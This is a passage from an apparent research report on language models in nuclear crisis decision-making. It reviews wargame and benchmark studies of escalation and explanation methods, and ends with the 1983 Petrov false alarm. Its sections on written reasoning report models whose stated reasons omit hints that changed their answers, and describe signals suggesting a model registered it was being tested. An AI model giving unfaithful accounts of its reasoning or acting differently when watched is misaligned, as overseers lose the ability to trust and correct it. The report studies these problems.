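| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14%, both times by accident |

### What the 95 per cent figure counts

Accounts of this study disagree about its most quoted number. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) first reports threats in 95 per cent of scenarios, but later quotes Payne saying that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of games. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reports use in 20 of 21 matches. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* puts use at about 75 per cent.

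The paper uses the 95 per cent figure for both outcomes. In 95 per cent of games both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, such as alerts or a demonstration explosion, and in 95 per cent at least one side reached 450 or above, the level where tactical nuclear strikes begin. Each share corresponds to 20 of 21 games. Payne likewise writes in a post on the study, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), that battlefield nuclear weapons were deployed in almost all games.

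But the count of "use" is slightly too broad. Two kinds of threat against an enemy's homeland have values of 850 and 950, higher than actual tactical strikes, so a game with such a threat counts even if nobody fired a weapon. Payne mentions three occasions when a state made a strategic threat in a crisis that had not crossed the nuclear threshold. If these were in three separate games and nobody fired later in any of them, the true figure for use would be 17 of 21 games, or 81 per cent. The totals also appear to include accidents, since both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars involved them. It is fair to say that most games involved nuclear use, but the exact share is uncertain.

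A share of games is also a crude measure, because one strike is enough to count a game, however long it is. Six of the 30 options are at 450 or above. The two sides made about 31 choices between them in a game of average length, so random play would have a 99.9 per cent chance of including at least one at that level. The models chose these options less often than random play would. Payne counts 28 such choices that were followed by another turn. Even if every final move in every game was also at that level, the total would be about 11 per cent of all choices, compared with 20 per cent under random play.

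No model ever chose any of the eight options for concession or withdrawal. Players choosing at random would have picked them about 175 times. The models sometimes reduced their level of violence, but the mildest action any of them took was to return all forces to their starting positions.

GPT-5.2's behaviour also depended heavily on the scenario. It reached 450 in one of its six appearances in open-ended games and in all eight in games with a deadline. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with different stories, so other details may have contributed. In one story, each leader learned that the side striking first would probably survive.

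The opposing models did not predict the change. In one game, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's 18 turns of restraint and forecast an all-out conventional mobilisation. GPT-5.2 instead chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident then turned into all-out war. Officers who had watched a model give cautious advice through a long, slow crisis could also wrongly expect it to stay cautious when time began to run out.

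### Different answers to the same question

Payne's 21 games covered six pairings and seven scenarios, which left little room for repeats, so they cannot show how often the same match would have ended differently. Earlier work suggested that this might happen often. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Shrivastava and colleagues in which models' decisions in a military crisis simulation changed when researchers reworded the prompt or ran the same prompt again.

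Jensen and colleagues tested language models on nuclear questions. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about how far to escalate in a crisis and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country the model was advising and adding sentences to the text. They gave each prompt to eight models, five times each, at a temperature of 1, shuffling the order of the options, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force.

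Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of its escalation answers. Threats were much more common. Together, threats and use ranged from 8 per cent of answers for ERNIE 4.5 to 23 per cent for GLM-4.7, both Chinese models.

All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. The figure ranged from 25 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 24 per cent of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

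Even a model that gave its most common answer 85 per cent of the time on every prompt would give five identical answers on only 44 per cent of prompts. At least four of its five answers would agree on about 84 per cent of prompts, but the benchmark found that level of agreement on only 67 per cent. Consistency must therefore vary between prompts, with nearly fixed answers to some and answers to others that vary almost freely. An officer who sees only one answer cannot tell which kind of prompt produced it.

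Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often. Instability explains much of DeepSeek's high rate of nuclear recommendations, since 78 per cent of them came on prompts to which it gave a non-nuclear answer in another run.

The country a model advised affected its answers more than added pressure in the wording did. Across all models, 31 per cent of answers were nuclear when the model advised North Korea, compared with 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because some of it may reflect real doctrine, such as Pakistan's threat of early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. An earlier benchmark by Jensen and others, summarised by Elbaum and Panter, had found models most aggressive when they played the United States or the United Kingdom. The results do not conflict, because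 the earlier benchmark tested older models and asked about foreign policy more broadly, but a user who relied on it to predict the later results would have been wrong.

### Asking in Japanese

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) examined whether the language of a question changes the advice. Each of nine models advised a fictional country, Alpha, in the last round of a contest over a resource. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, so a launch guaranteed victory without retaliation. The prompt did not mention civilians or ethics and said that Alpha's leaders expected to win. Alpha was losing, tied or winning, and Touchent ran each combination of model, position and language 30 times. The table gives the share of runs in which four of the models launched.

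| Model | Losing: English / Japanese | Tied: English / Japanese | Winning: English / Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% / 43% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% / 90% | 93% / 17% | 40% / 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 53% / 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 93% | 100% / 97% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 also launched less often in Japanese. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs whatever the language. English did not always produce the most launches. When Alpha was already winning, Gemini Pro launched in every French and Portuguese run, compared with 53 per cent of English runs.

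Claude Opus 4.6 translated the prompts, so a subtle difference in the Japanese text might have caused the effect. To check this, Touchent gave Sonnet the same English prompt each time and changed only the instruction on which language to use for its analysis. In the winning position, Sonnet launched in 93 per cent of runs when it reasoned in English and 37 per cent when it reasoned in Japanese, a gap that translation cannot explain. Japanese replies mentioned moral costs and civilian deaths more often, although a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

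Adding a sentence that required the model to write out its analysis in English raised the launch rate for the same English prompt from 40 per cent to 93 per cent. A staff officer could easily add such a sentence to keep clear records, without knowing that it affected the recommendation.

All three of these 2026 studies tested GPT-5.2. It recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers to the benchmark's escalation questions, reached the level of tactical use in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and all of its deadline games, and launched in at least 93 per cent of Touchent's runs in every position and language. These figures are compatible because the tasks differ greatly, but the benchmark result alone would have been a poor basis for predicting Touchent's.

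### Comparisons with people

There is less evidence that models differ from people. In 2024 Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. Jensen and colleagues report that the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when the scenario changed. Payne, Touchent, and Jensen and colleagues did not give people the tests they gave the models.

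Payne compares the models with history instead. All three treated total nuclear war as the outcome to avoid, whereas governments have avoided any nuclear use in war since 1945. This comparison is a little unfair, because those governments faced real consequences. League and Dawson (2026) note in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that human players in wargames also have a strong bias towards action. A fair test would have experts play Payne's games under the same rules, and some of them might fire nuclear weapons too.

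Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between language models provide data about language models and cannot replace human players in research on how people behave in a crisis. Most of the experiments in this section are about the models, so the objection does not affect their main results. It does apply to planners who want to use such games to predict what a foreign leader will do.

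A model can be hard to predict because it responds differently from people. Officers anticipate a colleague's advice partly by imagining what they themselves would say in the same position. This method fails if a model responds to a deadline or a turn of phrase that a colleague would ignore. Officers could still learn to expect a consistent difference, but variation between runs and prompt wordings is harder to work around.

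### How much the games explain

Critics have a good case that the rules of these games encourage escalation. In Payne's simulation, a model gained territory by choosing a more forceful action than its opponent, and it won if it gained enough. Another rule rewarded crossing the nuclear threshold. A threat to destroy cities counted as 850 only after either side had reached the level of tactical nuclear use. Before that it counted as 350, less than the 450 for a tactical strike. The simulation never showed the models these numbers, but it did show them how territory shifted after each turn.

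League and Dawson tested how goals affect AI players in a game between two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The players set their own agendas and described their moves freely. They avoided war both before and after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes began only when League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version just a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in both its goals and its free-form moves, so they say they cannot tell which difference mattered.

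This makes the high rates of nuclear use in Payne's and Touchent's studies poor estimates of how often a model would recommend it to a government. The experiments are still relevant, because military staffs work towards objectives and an officer using a model in a real crisis would probably type one into the prompt. If a single stated goal can change the advice from compromise to nuclear strikes, the wording of that goal is a safety issue.

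The models may also have treated the crises as fiction. Payne's prompts described one leader as "unpredictable, cunning, dramatic", and models in that role wrote about using their unpredictable reputation as a tool. Some of the aggression may therefore have come from playing the part as written. Payne answers that the models played both leaders and kept their distinct patterns in both roles. This supports the claim that models differ from one another, but does not show that any of them would behave the same way outside a story.

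Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. The refusals suggest that these models respond differently to games, so an officer might get a refusal or a recommendation to launch depending on how the situation is described.

Fixed lists of options have a measurable but smaller effect. Jensen and colleagues reran a sample of their prompts with "None of the above" as an extra choice. The models chose it in 12 of 64 answers on escalation and 28 of 72 on the other subjects. Most of the alternatives they proposed combined listed options or attached conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. For 28 of the 40 alternatives, at least one of two reviewers judged that the response matched the model's usual answer. Of the other 12, eight moved towards restraint or cooperation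 and four towards more force. The lists seem to have made the models look slightly more aggressive than they otherwise would have, though the sample is small.

Another weakness of Rivera and colleagues' design is that a language model also determined what happened in the world after each day's moves. Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, warns that such a referee can itself cause escalation. If it describes a minor naval exercise as a blockade, every player responds to a blockade. Matlin argues that no wargame using language models should inform plans or crisis decisions without an auditable safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe for that purpose. On this view, the games are useful mainly for finding failures in the models.

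By late 2026 developers had released successors to all the models in the 2026 studies, and these may behave quite differently. Providers may also update a model without notice while keeping its name. These frequent changes are a good reason not to quote GPT-5.2's launch rate as a fact about AI in general, but they also make AI less predictable for military users.

### How far instructions and settings reduced escalation

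Elbaum and Panter argue that alarm about models escalating conflicts is premature, because users with no technical training can reduce the escalation. They repeated the calm version of Rivera and colleagues' game with Mistral-7B, a small model that they expected to be hard to restrain. They changed the temperature or added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800 words, and ran each version ten times.

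The table sets their results beside changes from the other experiments, some of which made escalation worse.

| Change | Model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature lowered from 1 to 0.01 | Mistral-7B | Average escalation score | 6.4 | 3.3 |
| Instruction to balance goals against risks | Mistral-7B | Average escalation score | 6.4 | 4.6 |
| Instruction to consider de-escalation | Mistral-7B | Average escalation score | 6.4 | 2.8 |
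| Reasoning in Japanese instead of English | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Launches from a winning position | 93% | 37% |
| Added instruction to reason in English | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Launches from a winning position | 40% | 93% |
| Scenarios with a deadline instead of open-ended ones | GPT-5.2 | Games reaching the level of tactical use | 17% | 100% |
| Added sentences about national survival and a strategic strike | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Answers with a nuclear threat or use | – | 8 points higher |

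The instruction to consider de-escalation worked best, cutting the average score by 57 per cent. Nuclear actions fell from about six in the ten original simulations to none, although ten runs are too few to show that the instruction prevents such a rare action. Adding a summary of research on escalation to the prompt as background lowered the score by only 8 per cent. Telling the model what to think about apparently helped more than giving it information. Even with the best settings, the countries escalated somewhat over the 14 days.

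These are large reductions for so little effort, and any organisation that uses such models should probably adopt similar measures. But the measures work because a few words can change the output, so other words in the prompt can undo their effect. A real crisis prompt would contain intelligence reports, deadlines and statements about national survival, many written by people who were not considering how they would affect a model. Nobody in these studies tested whether an instruction to de-escalate still works when the rest of the prompt encourages escalation.

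Elbaum and Panter also did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 was the most restrained model and lost every game against the other two. The scoring rules were partly responsible, but the result also suggests a problem with judging models by escalation alone. A model instructed to avoid escalation might also play down evidence of a real attack, and its lower escalation score would still count as an improvement.

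## Explaining an output and checking the explanation

An officer who gets a surprising warning from software will want to know the reasons for it. Software can almost always supply something that looks like an explanation, such as a highlighted image or a paragraph of prose, but that explanation may not be faithful. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) quotes a 2020 definition by the researchers Jacovi and Goldberg, in which a faithful explanation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". An unfaithful explanation can still sound entirely reasonable to anyone who reads it, so checking faithfulness usually takes an experiment on the model.

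### Who needs an explanation, and for what

Sheh and Monteath (2026) point out in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* that different uses of AI call for different information. In nuclear warning, even people looking at the same output need different information.

| Person | Question | Time | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Why does the model fail on this kind of input? | Weeks | The model's internal workings and the training data behind the failure |
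| Watch officer | Is this alarm real? | A minute or two | Which sensors raised the score, and a way to check them directly |
| President or adviser | Should I act on this assessment? | Minutes | The evidence, the assumptions and what would change the conclusion |
| Investigator | What went wrong, and who is responsible? | Months | The stored inputs, the exact version of the model and a record of what each person saw |

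The explanation a person needs depends on their role. A diagram of a thousand internal connections could occupy an engineer for a week but would be useless to a watch officer. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, asks whether a commander needs to understand how every node of a system connects to the others. A president with a few minutes to decide almost certainly does not. Investigators can rerun a model after an incident only if the system was designed beforehand to save its inputs and version.

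Presenters at workshops summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2025) were more concerned about AI outputs meant to support a rapid decision than about outputs that people can validate without time pressure.

### Models simple enough to read

The safest way to explain an output is to use a model that people can read. A decision tree, for example, is a flow chart of questions about the data. A small tree for detecting launches might check whether a hot spot has lasted twenty seconds, whether it is accelerating and whether a radar has a matching track. The path through these questions to the answer is the calculation itself, so nobody has to test separately whether it explains the answer faithfully. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, expects most current and near-future military AI to be simple enough to understand in roughly this way.

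This works less well for raw images. A tree that tested a million pixels would be unreadable, so designers may use a neural network to classify whether a hot spot is a rocket plume and feed the result into the tree. Analysts can then read the tree, but they cannot follow how the network made that classification, which is the hardest part of the judgement.

Engineers can also keep a complex model and train a readable one, called a surrogate, to copy its answers. They test the surrogate by comparing the two models' answers on new data. Marijan warns that surrogates only approximate the original, and cites scholars who call much of what such methods offer "ersatz understanding". A surrogate can agree with the original on nearly all recorded events and still differ on the unusual ones, which an officer would ask about.

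### Maps of influential inputs

Engineers often use heat maps to explain an image model's output. In a common version, software calculates how much the model's score for one possible answer would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, then colours the most influential pixels. The map shows an analyst which parts of the image the model was sensitive to, but not which features of those parts mattered.

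Wood describes an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin that uses two heat maps of the same photograph of a dog. One shows the evidence that the animal is a Siberian husky and the other shows the evidence that it is a transverse flute, yet the two maps look remarkably similar. A heat map of a satellite image might likewise highlight the same bright spot whether the model's answer was "missile" or "sunlight on a cloud", and the analyst would learn nothing about how the model chose between them.

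Engineers can test a heat map by covering the highlighted pixels and running the model again. If the score hardly falls, the map was probably wrong. A fall is weaker evidence that the map is right, because a picture with a hole in it is an unfamiliar input, which can lower the score by itself. Engineers can also replace the trained parameters with random numbers and redraw the map. If the new map looks much the same, the original mostly reflects edges and bright spots in the image rather than what the model learned.

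### Shapley values

Shapley values divide a score among the inputs that produced it. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to share out the winnings of a group of players. The method takes in the model's score for every combination of inputs and gives each input a credit:

credit for input i = sum, over every group S of the other inputs, of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

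Here n is the number of inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the group S, and v(S) is the score when only those inputs are present. An exclamation mark after a number means the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to that number, so 3! is 6, and 0! counts as 1. The formula is equivalent to adding the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much the score rises when input i is added.

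Suppose a model combines infrared and radar signals into an alarm score. The score is 0.01 with neither signal, 0.31 with infrared alone, 0.11 with radar alone and 0.91 with both. The two signals can be added in only two orders.

| Order | Rise from infrared | Rise from radar |
|---|---|---|
| Infrared first | 0.31 − 0.01 = 0.30 | 0.91 − 0.31 = 0.60 |
| Radar first | 0.91 − 0.11 = 0.80 | 0.11 − 0.01 = 0.10 |
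| Average (Shapley value) | 0.55 | 0.35 |

The credits add up to 0.90, the difference between the full score and the score with no signals. This always holds for exact Shapley values, so it is a good check on the arithmetic, but people can still misread the credits. Without the infrared signal, the score would fall to 0.11, because 0.50 of the score appears only when both sensors report together. The formula splits that 0.50 equally between the two sensors, which leaves the infrared signal with a credit of 0.55. An officer might wrongly expect the score to fall by only that amount, to 0.36.

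A different model with scores of 0.01, 0.56, 0.36 and 0.91 has exactly the same Shapley values. If the alarm sounds at 0.5, this model needs only the infrared signal, while the original one needs both. The Shapley values do not show this difference, which is probably the most important fact about the model in a warning system that relies on confirmation by two kinds of sensor.

The credits also depend on what "without radar" means. The scores above might describe a radar that is switched off. If the radar is working but detects nothing, the score with infrared alone might be 0.02 instead of 0.31. With the other scores unchanged, infrared's credit drops to about 0.41 and radar's rises to about 0.50, which makes radar look more important. A larger model with fifty inputs has about a quadrillion combinations of them, so software has to estimate the credits from a sample.

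Suppose both signals came from a training tape of a simulated attack, like the one that appeared on NORAD's screens in 1979. The model receives the same numbers as in a real attack, so the four scores and the credits of 0.55 and 0.35 stay the same. The explanation is perfectly faithful because it correctly accounts for the score, but it doesn't show whether any missiles exist. No test of faithfulness would reveal this problem, because such tests compare an explanation only with the model. The credits could still help an officer decide which sensor crew to telephone first.

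### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input data that would have led to a different answer. Given the original data and the alternative answer, the software searches for the smallest change that would produce that answer. For example, the explanation might be that the alarm would not have sounded if the hot spot had lasted less than eighteen seconds. Engineers can easily check this by feeding the changed data into the model and seeing whether the alarm still sounds.

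Counterfactuals show a difference between the two models that the Shapley values did not. With the alarm threshold at 0.5, the original two-sensor model needs both signals to sound the alarm, since its score drops to 0.11 without infrared and 0.31 without radar. The other model scores 0.36 without infrared, which is too low to sound the alarm, but 0.56 without radar, which is high enough.

The method's weakness is that many different changes can flip the same answer, and the smallest may be useless to an officer. The smallest change to an image may be noise too faint to see, and the smallest change to flight data may produce a combination of speed and altitude that no missile could have. Designers can restrict the search to realistic changes, but they must then decide what a realistic attack looks like, so their assumptions about the enemy become part of the explanation.

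### A language model's written reasoning

Language models can write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This needs only the prompt, and because the result is ordinary prose, it is the easiest kind of explanation for a busy officer to read. But the model generates this text word by word like any other output, and it is not guaranteed to match the computation behind the answer.

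The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes several kinds of mismatch between a model's written reasoning and how it reached its answer. In one experiment, models changed their answers when researchers reordered the options in a multiple-choice question, then gave logical-sounding reasons that didn't mention the order. In another, models corrected a mistake internally but left it in their written reasoning.

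Researchers often test faithfulness by asking a model the same question with and without a hint, such as a remark that someone favours answer B. If the hint changes the answer, faithful reasoning should mention it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested six kinds of hint on 12 downloadable reasoning models, using 498 questions. Across the roughly 10,000 cases in which a hint changed the answer, the share of written reasoning that mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Earlier tests by other researchers found rates of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

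Small differences between these rates mean little, because Young also found that three automatic methods of grading the same answers gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The rates also varied with the kind of hint, and models acknowledged hints that invited them to agree with someone's opinion in only 53.9 per cent of cases. If a prompt mentions a general's belief that an attack has begun, that belief could therefore influence the model's assessment without appearing among its stated reasons.

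Many reasoning models produce a long working text followed by a shorter final answer. In a keyword count, acknowledgements of the hint appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the working texts, compared with 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Staff who saw only the final answer would miss most of these acknowledgements, so any system using such a model should at least preserve the working text.

Even when every sentence in a model's reasoning is relevant, readers may not be able to tell which ones affected the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, cut off a model's reasoning after each step, had the model finish it 50 times from that point, and measured how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, a step that considered a possible error in the setup had no effect on how often this happened. A similar-looking step about the position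 of one point raised the chance of the original answer from about 52 to 94 per cent. Other language models that read the reasoning identified the important steps better than a simple baseline, but fell far short of the best accuracy the measurements allowed.

The answer may also be largely settled before the visible reasoning starts. When Du and colleagues switched on the reasoning mode of one small model, the share of responses that were likely, from the first step onwards, to reach the correct answer rose from 24 to 61 per cent. They studied mathematics problems and mostly small models, so the figures may not apply to military advice. They also cite evidence that written reasoning tends to be more faithful when a model needs it to do the task. The reasoning in a long comparison of radar tracks may therefore deserve more trust than a paragraph explaining a quick judgement of an enemy's intentions.

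An investigator could use the cutting method after an incident. A text with 300 steps would require about 15,000 reruns, which is feasible over a few days but probably not during an alarm.

### Studying a model's internal workings

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain how a model's activations, the values it computes while processing an input, lead to its output. The best test of an explanation is to change one of these values and see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

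*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) uses a 2025 experiment as its benchmark. Researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Using a more readable imitation of the model, they found an internal signal for Texas that became active before the answer "Austin". When they suppressed it and put in a signal for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the explanation had been wrong, the answer would probably not have changed in this way. But the work took a lot of human effort for a single short question, and an assessment of a nuclear crisis would draw on far more information.

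*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that produces readable descriptions automatically. One copy of a language model learns to turn a list of activations into English, and another learns to turn the English back into activations. The closer the reconstructed list is to the original, the higher the score. The descriptions preserved enough information for the second copy to recover about 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

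The method has already helped engineers find faulty training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of that language. This led the engineers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They could then confirm the explanation by looking at the data.

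The details of a description are less reliable. For example, a description of a text about a dynasty may name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring words. They also tested whether the descriptions relate to what the model does. When Opus 4.6 was about to use "rabbit" as a rhyme, they edited the description to be about a mouse, converted the edit into activations and added them to the model. The rhyme changed about half the time.

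Šekrst and Geld object that accurate reconstruction shows only that a description identifies the activations, not that it is true. A cloakroom ticket that wrongly said "red scarf" would still identify the right coat if both attendants used it consistently. Descriptions suggesting that Claude had internally registered that it was in a test appeared more often in test transcripts than in real use, but they argue that a signal that only reflected artificial-looking prompts would do the same. A planner trying to tell whether a model was treating a real crisis as a wargame would face the same ambiguity.

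Opinions differ on how fast interpretability research is progressing. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, by 2024 and 2025 separate teams that mapped the same model were getting different results, and uses such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods. More recently, the company Goodfire estimated that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. A neuron is one of the small computing units in a network, and a pole is apparently one direction of its activity. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, considers the work important but partly overstated. Even if the estimate is right, knowing what each neuron responds to would not explain how thousands of them combined to produce a particular warning.

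### The dispute over whether explanations are necessary

Herbert Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* contains the elements of an argument that they are. Laid out in steps, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Machine learning finds statistical associations in data.
2. Associations alone cannot provide causal reasons.
3. Some decisions require causal reasons, and the decision to use nuclear weapons is among them.
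4. A leader who receives only the software's conclusion has nothing else with which to check it.
5. The leader should therefore not base a nuclear decision on such a conclusion alone.

Lin says most of this outright but leaves a gap in the third step. He writes that statistical explanations are entirely adequate for many purposes and that others need causal ones, but he does not say which nuclear tasks need which kind. The step is doubtful for launch detection, because a detector that has recognised thousands of rockets is useful even if nobody knows how it does so. It is more convincing for judging intentions. A leader needs to know whether an enemy is moving its submarines out of fear or to prepare an attack, because the right response may be very different.

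The second step is partly true but too strong. Studying a model cannot establish what caused the signals it received, as the training-tape example shows. But the Dallas experiment gave a causal reason for a model's answer, using the kind of additional technique that Lin allows for.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group, argues that AI outputs are unpredictable because people cannot observe how AI reaches them. This does not follow, since operators may be able to predict a model's outputs without being able to explain them.

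This distinction is central to Wood's case. His paper is mainly about autonomous weapons, and his argument has four premises:

1. Responsible use requires a person who can predict when a system will work and when it will fail.
2. Long experience with a particular system can give a person this ability without knowledge of its internal reasons.
3. Explanations add little during use and can do harm.
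4. Developers who act in good faith will have trained and tested the system extensively.

He concludes that explanations are valuable mainly to the people who design systems and find their faults, and that close teamwork between person and machine matters more for users.

Wood supports the second premise by comparing AI to military dogs. A handler cannot look into a dog's mind but learns when it will behave and when it may not, and can predict what it will do better than an animal psychologist who has just met it. Wood says he can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, but that a written guide to them would not help a stranger much. As for the third premise, a short explanation leaves out subtle factors, while a long one takes time and expertise that soldiers in combat do not have. Explanations might also persuade commanders that anyone can operate a system without much training.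 Wood warns against expecting too much of explainability but does not oppose it.

*AI In The Line Of Fire*, an article on AI and nuclear threats, says that people with authority to engage targets must understand an AI system's capabilities and limitations before it enters nuclear command networks. This requirement is compatible with the view above, because they could meet it without knowing the reasons for each output.

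William Boothby, a retired legal officer of the Royal Air Force, is less comfortable with relying on performance. In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), he asks whether good test results are enough if a system may be reaching the right answers for the wrong reasons. If nearly all the missile launches in an archive came from known test ranges, a model could learn to recognise the places instead of the plumes, pass every test based on that archive and then miss a launch from a mobile vehicle in a forest. A heat map that highlighted the surrounding terrain might reveal this flaw without any data from a real attack. Wood could accept this example, since the person reading the map would be an engineer.

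### Human judgement is opaque too

People also make decisions for reasons they cannot fully state. Wood notes that dog owners rely on cues they could not put into words, and Šekrst and Geld cite psychological research in which people's accounts of their own thinking differ from the processes behind it. If a president may act on the advice of a general whose brain nobody can inspect, it seems inconsistent to reject software for being opaque.

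Boothby replies that people can identify, understand and learn from human errors, whereas it may be impossible to find out, at least quickly, what went wrong inside an AI system. This difference is real, but it does not always favour people, because investigators can rerun a saved model thousands of times with one input changed, which they can never do with an officer. But a general can answer unexpected questions about experience and sources, and bears responsibility for the advice. Several generals are also less likely to all make the same mistake than several copies of one model.

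Boothby suggests that a decision to use nuclear weapons may require trust of ten out of ten. Taken literally, this standard would also rule out human advisers. It is more useful to ask what an adviser adds to the other evidence and what happens if the advice is wrong.

### Can nuclear software count as "well tested"?

Wood's second and fourth premises both depend on experience, and some nuclear tasks provide much more of it than others. Watch officers see thousands of harmless launches and soon learn whether the software classified them correctly, so they could come to know a launch detector much as a handler knows a dog. But they have never seen it operate during a nuclear attack. Presidents and their advisers have even less experience with the system because they rarely use it.

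Opacity can make gaps in testing harder to notice. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weapon that engineers train on varied landscapes but validate only in temperate parts of Europe. If they keep adjusting it to improve its results there, it may perform worse in the tropics. Nuclear warning software faces a similar risk if engineers keep adjusting it to perform well on peacetime data.

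An AI's judgements about intentions can hardly be tested well. Lin considers AI less risky where people can compare its output with a clear ground truth, and says that assessing intent lacks one. Historians still disagree about what Soviet leaders feared in 1983, so even decades later a tester could not say whether a model had assessed those fears correctly.

Wood has since warned against applying arguments about one kind of military AI to another. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) write that the problems of weapons with limited autonomy mostly concern reliability, predictability and targeting mistakes, while decision-support software can also affect the human decision by how it presents a recommendation. Wood's case against relying on explanations in combat is therefore weaker for software that advises a president, whose only task at that point is to judge the advice.

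A list of the reports behind an assessment, with their dates and the main alternative interpretation, would probably be more useful for that purpose than Shapley values or a description of activations. The president's staff could check the reports, even though the list might not be a faithful account of what produced the output. A ten-year-old report would be a reason for doubt regardless of how the model had used it.

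## How people use machine advice under time pressure

An explanation of how a warning was produced helps only if the person who receives it uses it well. People sometimes accept a machine's wrong answer or reject a right one, and a deadline of a few minutes leaves little chance to correct either mistake. In the best-known Cold War case, a Soviet officer correctly rejected a false warning.

### Stanislav Petrov and the five missiles

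Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded a bunker south of Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. A siren sounded and a red screen showed the word "launch". In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), which draws on an interview with him, he recalls that the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest". The system then reported four more launches, and the alert changed to "missile strike".

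*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reconstructs the likely cause. The satellite on watch was almost 32,000 km above the Earth and viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, which its designers had chosen so that the atmosphere would absorb unwanted sunlight. That night the satellite, a missile base in Montana and the sun lined up, and high clouds over the base probably reflected sunlight into the sensors. As more clouds reflected the light, the computer counted more launches.

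Petrov doubted the alert for reasons that the computer could not take into account. He believed that the United States would start a war with a massive attack, not five missiles. The alert had supposedly passed 28 or 29 levels of checks, and he found its strength and clarity suspicious. The satellite system was also new that year.

Petrov had few ways to check the warning. A second group of operators, also watching for American missiles, told him that they had registered none, but his instructions were to rely on the computer's output. According to Forden and colleagues, ground radars might give 15 minutes' warning and the satellites about 30, so for roughly the first 15 minutes radar could neither confirm nor refute a launch. Petrov telephoned headquarters and reported a malfunction. He later told a Russian news agency that he had called after two minutes. He knew that he had been right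 only after 23 minutes, when nothing had landed.

It is unclear how close the Petrov incident came to a launch. The BBC describes retaliation as almost certain if Petrov had confirmed the attack. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020) disputes this, relying on the retired general Vasily Lata. Lata says the satellites were still being tested and were not yet part of the control loop. He also says a higher warning centre would have compared the alarm with other sensors before anyone informed the country's leaders. The article also notes that Petrov's story changed between interviews, including on whether he was allowed to use the other operators' reports.

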